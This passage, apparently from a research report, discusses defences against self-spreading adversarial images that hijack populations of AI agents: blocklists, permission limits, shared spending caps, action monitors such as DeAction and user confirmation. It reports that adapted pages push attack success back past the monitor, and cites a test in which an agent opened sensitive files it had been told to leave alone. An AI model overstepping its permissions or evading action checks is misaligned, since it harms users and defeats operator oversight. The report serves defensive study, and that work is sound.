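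The bigger difficulty is that the undefended agents would need new software to check the signatures. An operator who can change the software has less need for a remedy that spreads by itself. The issuer could instead publish a signed list of known virus images, and each agent could delete any file on the list. That would remove the virus without adding a dominant image, and operators could choose whether to subscribe. A list of exact files would miss altered copies, so an attacker could respond by releasing many variants. None of the experiments on infectious images tested signing or such a list.

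### What recovery can't undo

Even if all five premises held, recovery would only return the agents to normal. It would not undo actions they had already taken, such as making a payment or deleting a folder that had no backup.

The infection rates don't show how much harm could accumulate between measurements. For Cowpox with a six-pixel frame, interpolating between the published current rates gives at least ten harmful outputs per agent, or well over a thousand in a population of 128. If each output were a payment, agents would have made more than a thousand payments before the cure brought the current rate down to 3%. FLP would do far better, since no more than seven agents ever misbehaved in its main tests, but even seven wrong payments could be serious.

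An attack that needs only one action can also succeed before a detector responds. In the tests with fixed pages and an agent that saw only screenshots, SnapGuard stopped every run before the agent could interact with the attacker's page. The attacker still succeeded in 24.3% of all runs, because some pop-ups started a download with one click, without needing another page. About 73% of the download attacks succeeded.

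Limiting an agent's permissions limits what an infection can make it do. An agent that only describes pictures doesn't need a tool for sending money, and without one it can't be made to send any. The software has to enforce the limit, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In one test by Qiao and colleagues, an agent that could read files had been told to leave sensitive ones alone. It opened one such file in two of five runs when asked to, and in all five when the request described the file as harmless. This was a small test on an old model, Llama 3 8B, but removing the agent's access to the file would have worked on any model.

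Limits also have to cover the whole population. If each of 128 agents may spend $100 without approval, an outbreak can make them spend $12,800 in total without any agent exceeding its own limit. A shared limit would stop the losses sooner, and an unusual number of identical payments could be a sign of infection.

When an agent does need a powerful tool, the software can check each action before it runs. DeAction does this by asking another model whether the action fits the task, and its results show that this gives limited protection. It cut the attacks' success rate from 92.0% to 60.9% on agents that saw only screenshots, but adapted pages raised the rate back to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model, so it might do better with the original. DeAction also judged what was visible on the screen, which didn't show a button's real destination.

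Louck's rule avoids that weakness by checking where an address came from, and it stopped every attack in his 2026 tests. But it sends doubtful cases to the user for approval, and tests on language models can't show how carefully people would read those requests.

If users were asked to confirm too many actions, many would probably start approving everything. On agents that read page elements, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs, so sending every alarm to the user would interrupt about seven in ten ordinary tasks. Confirmation seems more useful for a short list of actions, such as paying a new recipient or deleting files permanently. The request should show the amount, address or file taken directly from the tool call, because an infected agent might describe it wrongly.

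The software could also delay the permanent step of some actions. It could move files to a recycle bin or hold payments for a day, so that an operator who discovered an outbreak could cancel what the infected agents had started. The delay would have to be longer than the time it takes to notice the infection, so it would do little against an image that takes effect only under a rare condition. It also wouldn't help with leaked data, which nobody can take back once it is sent.
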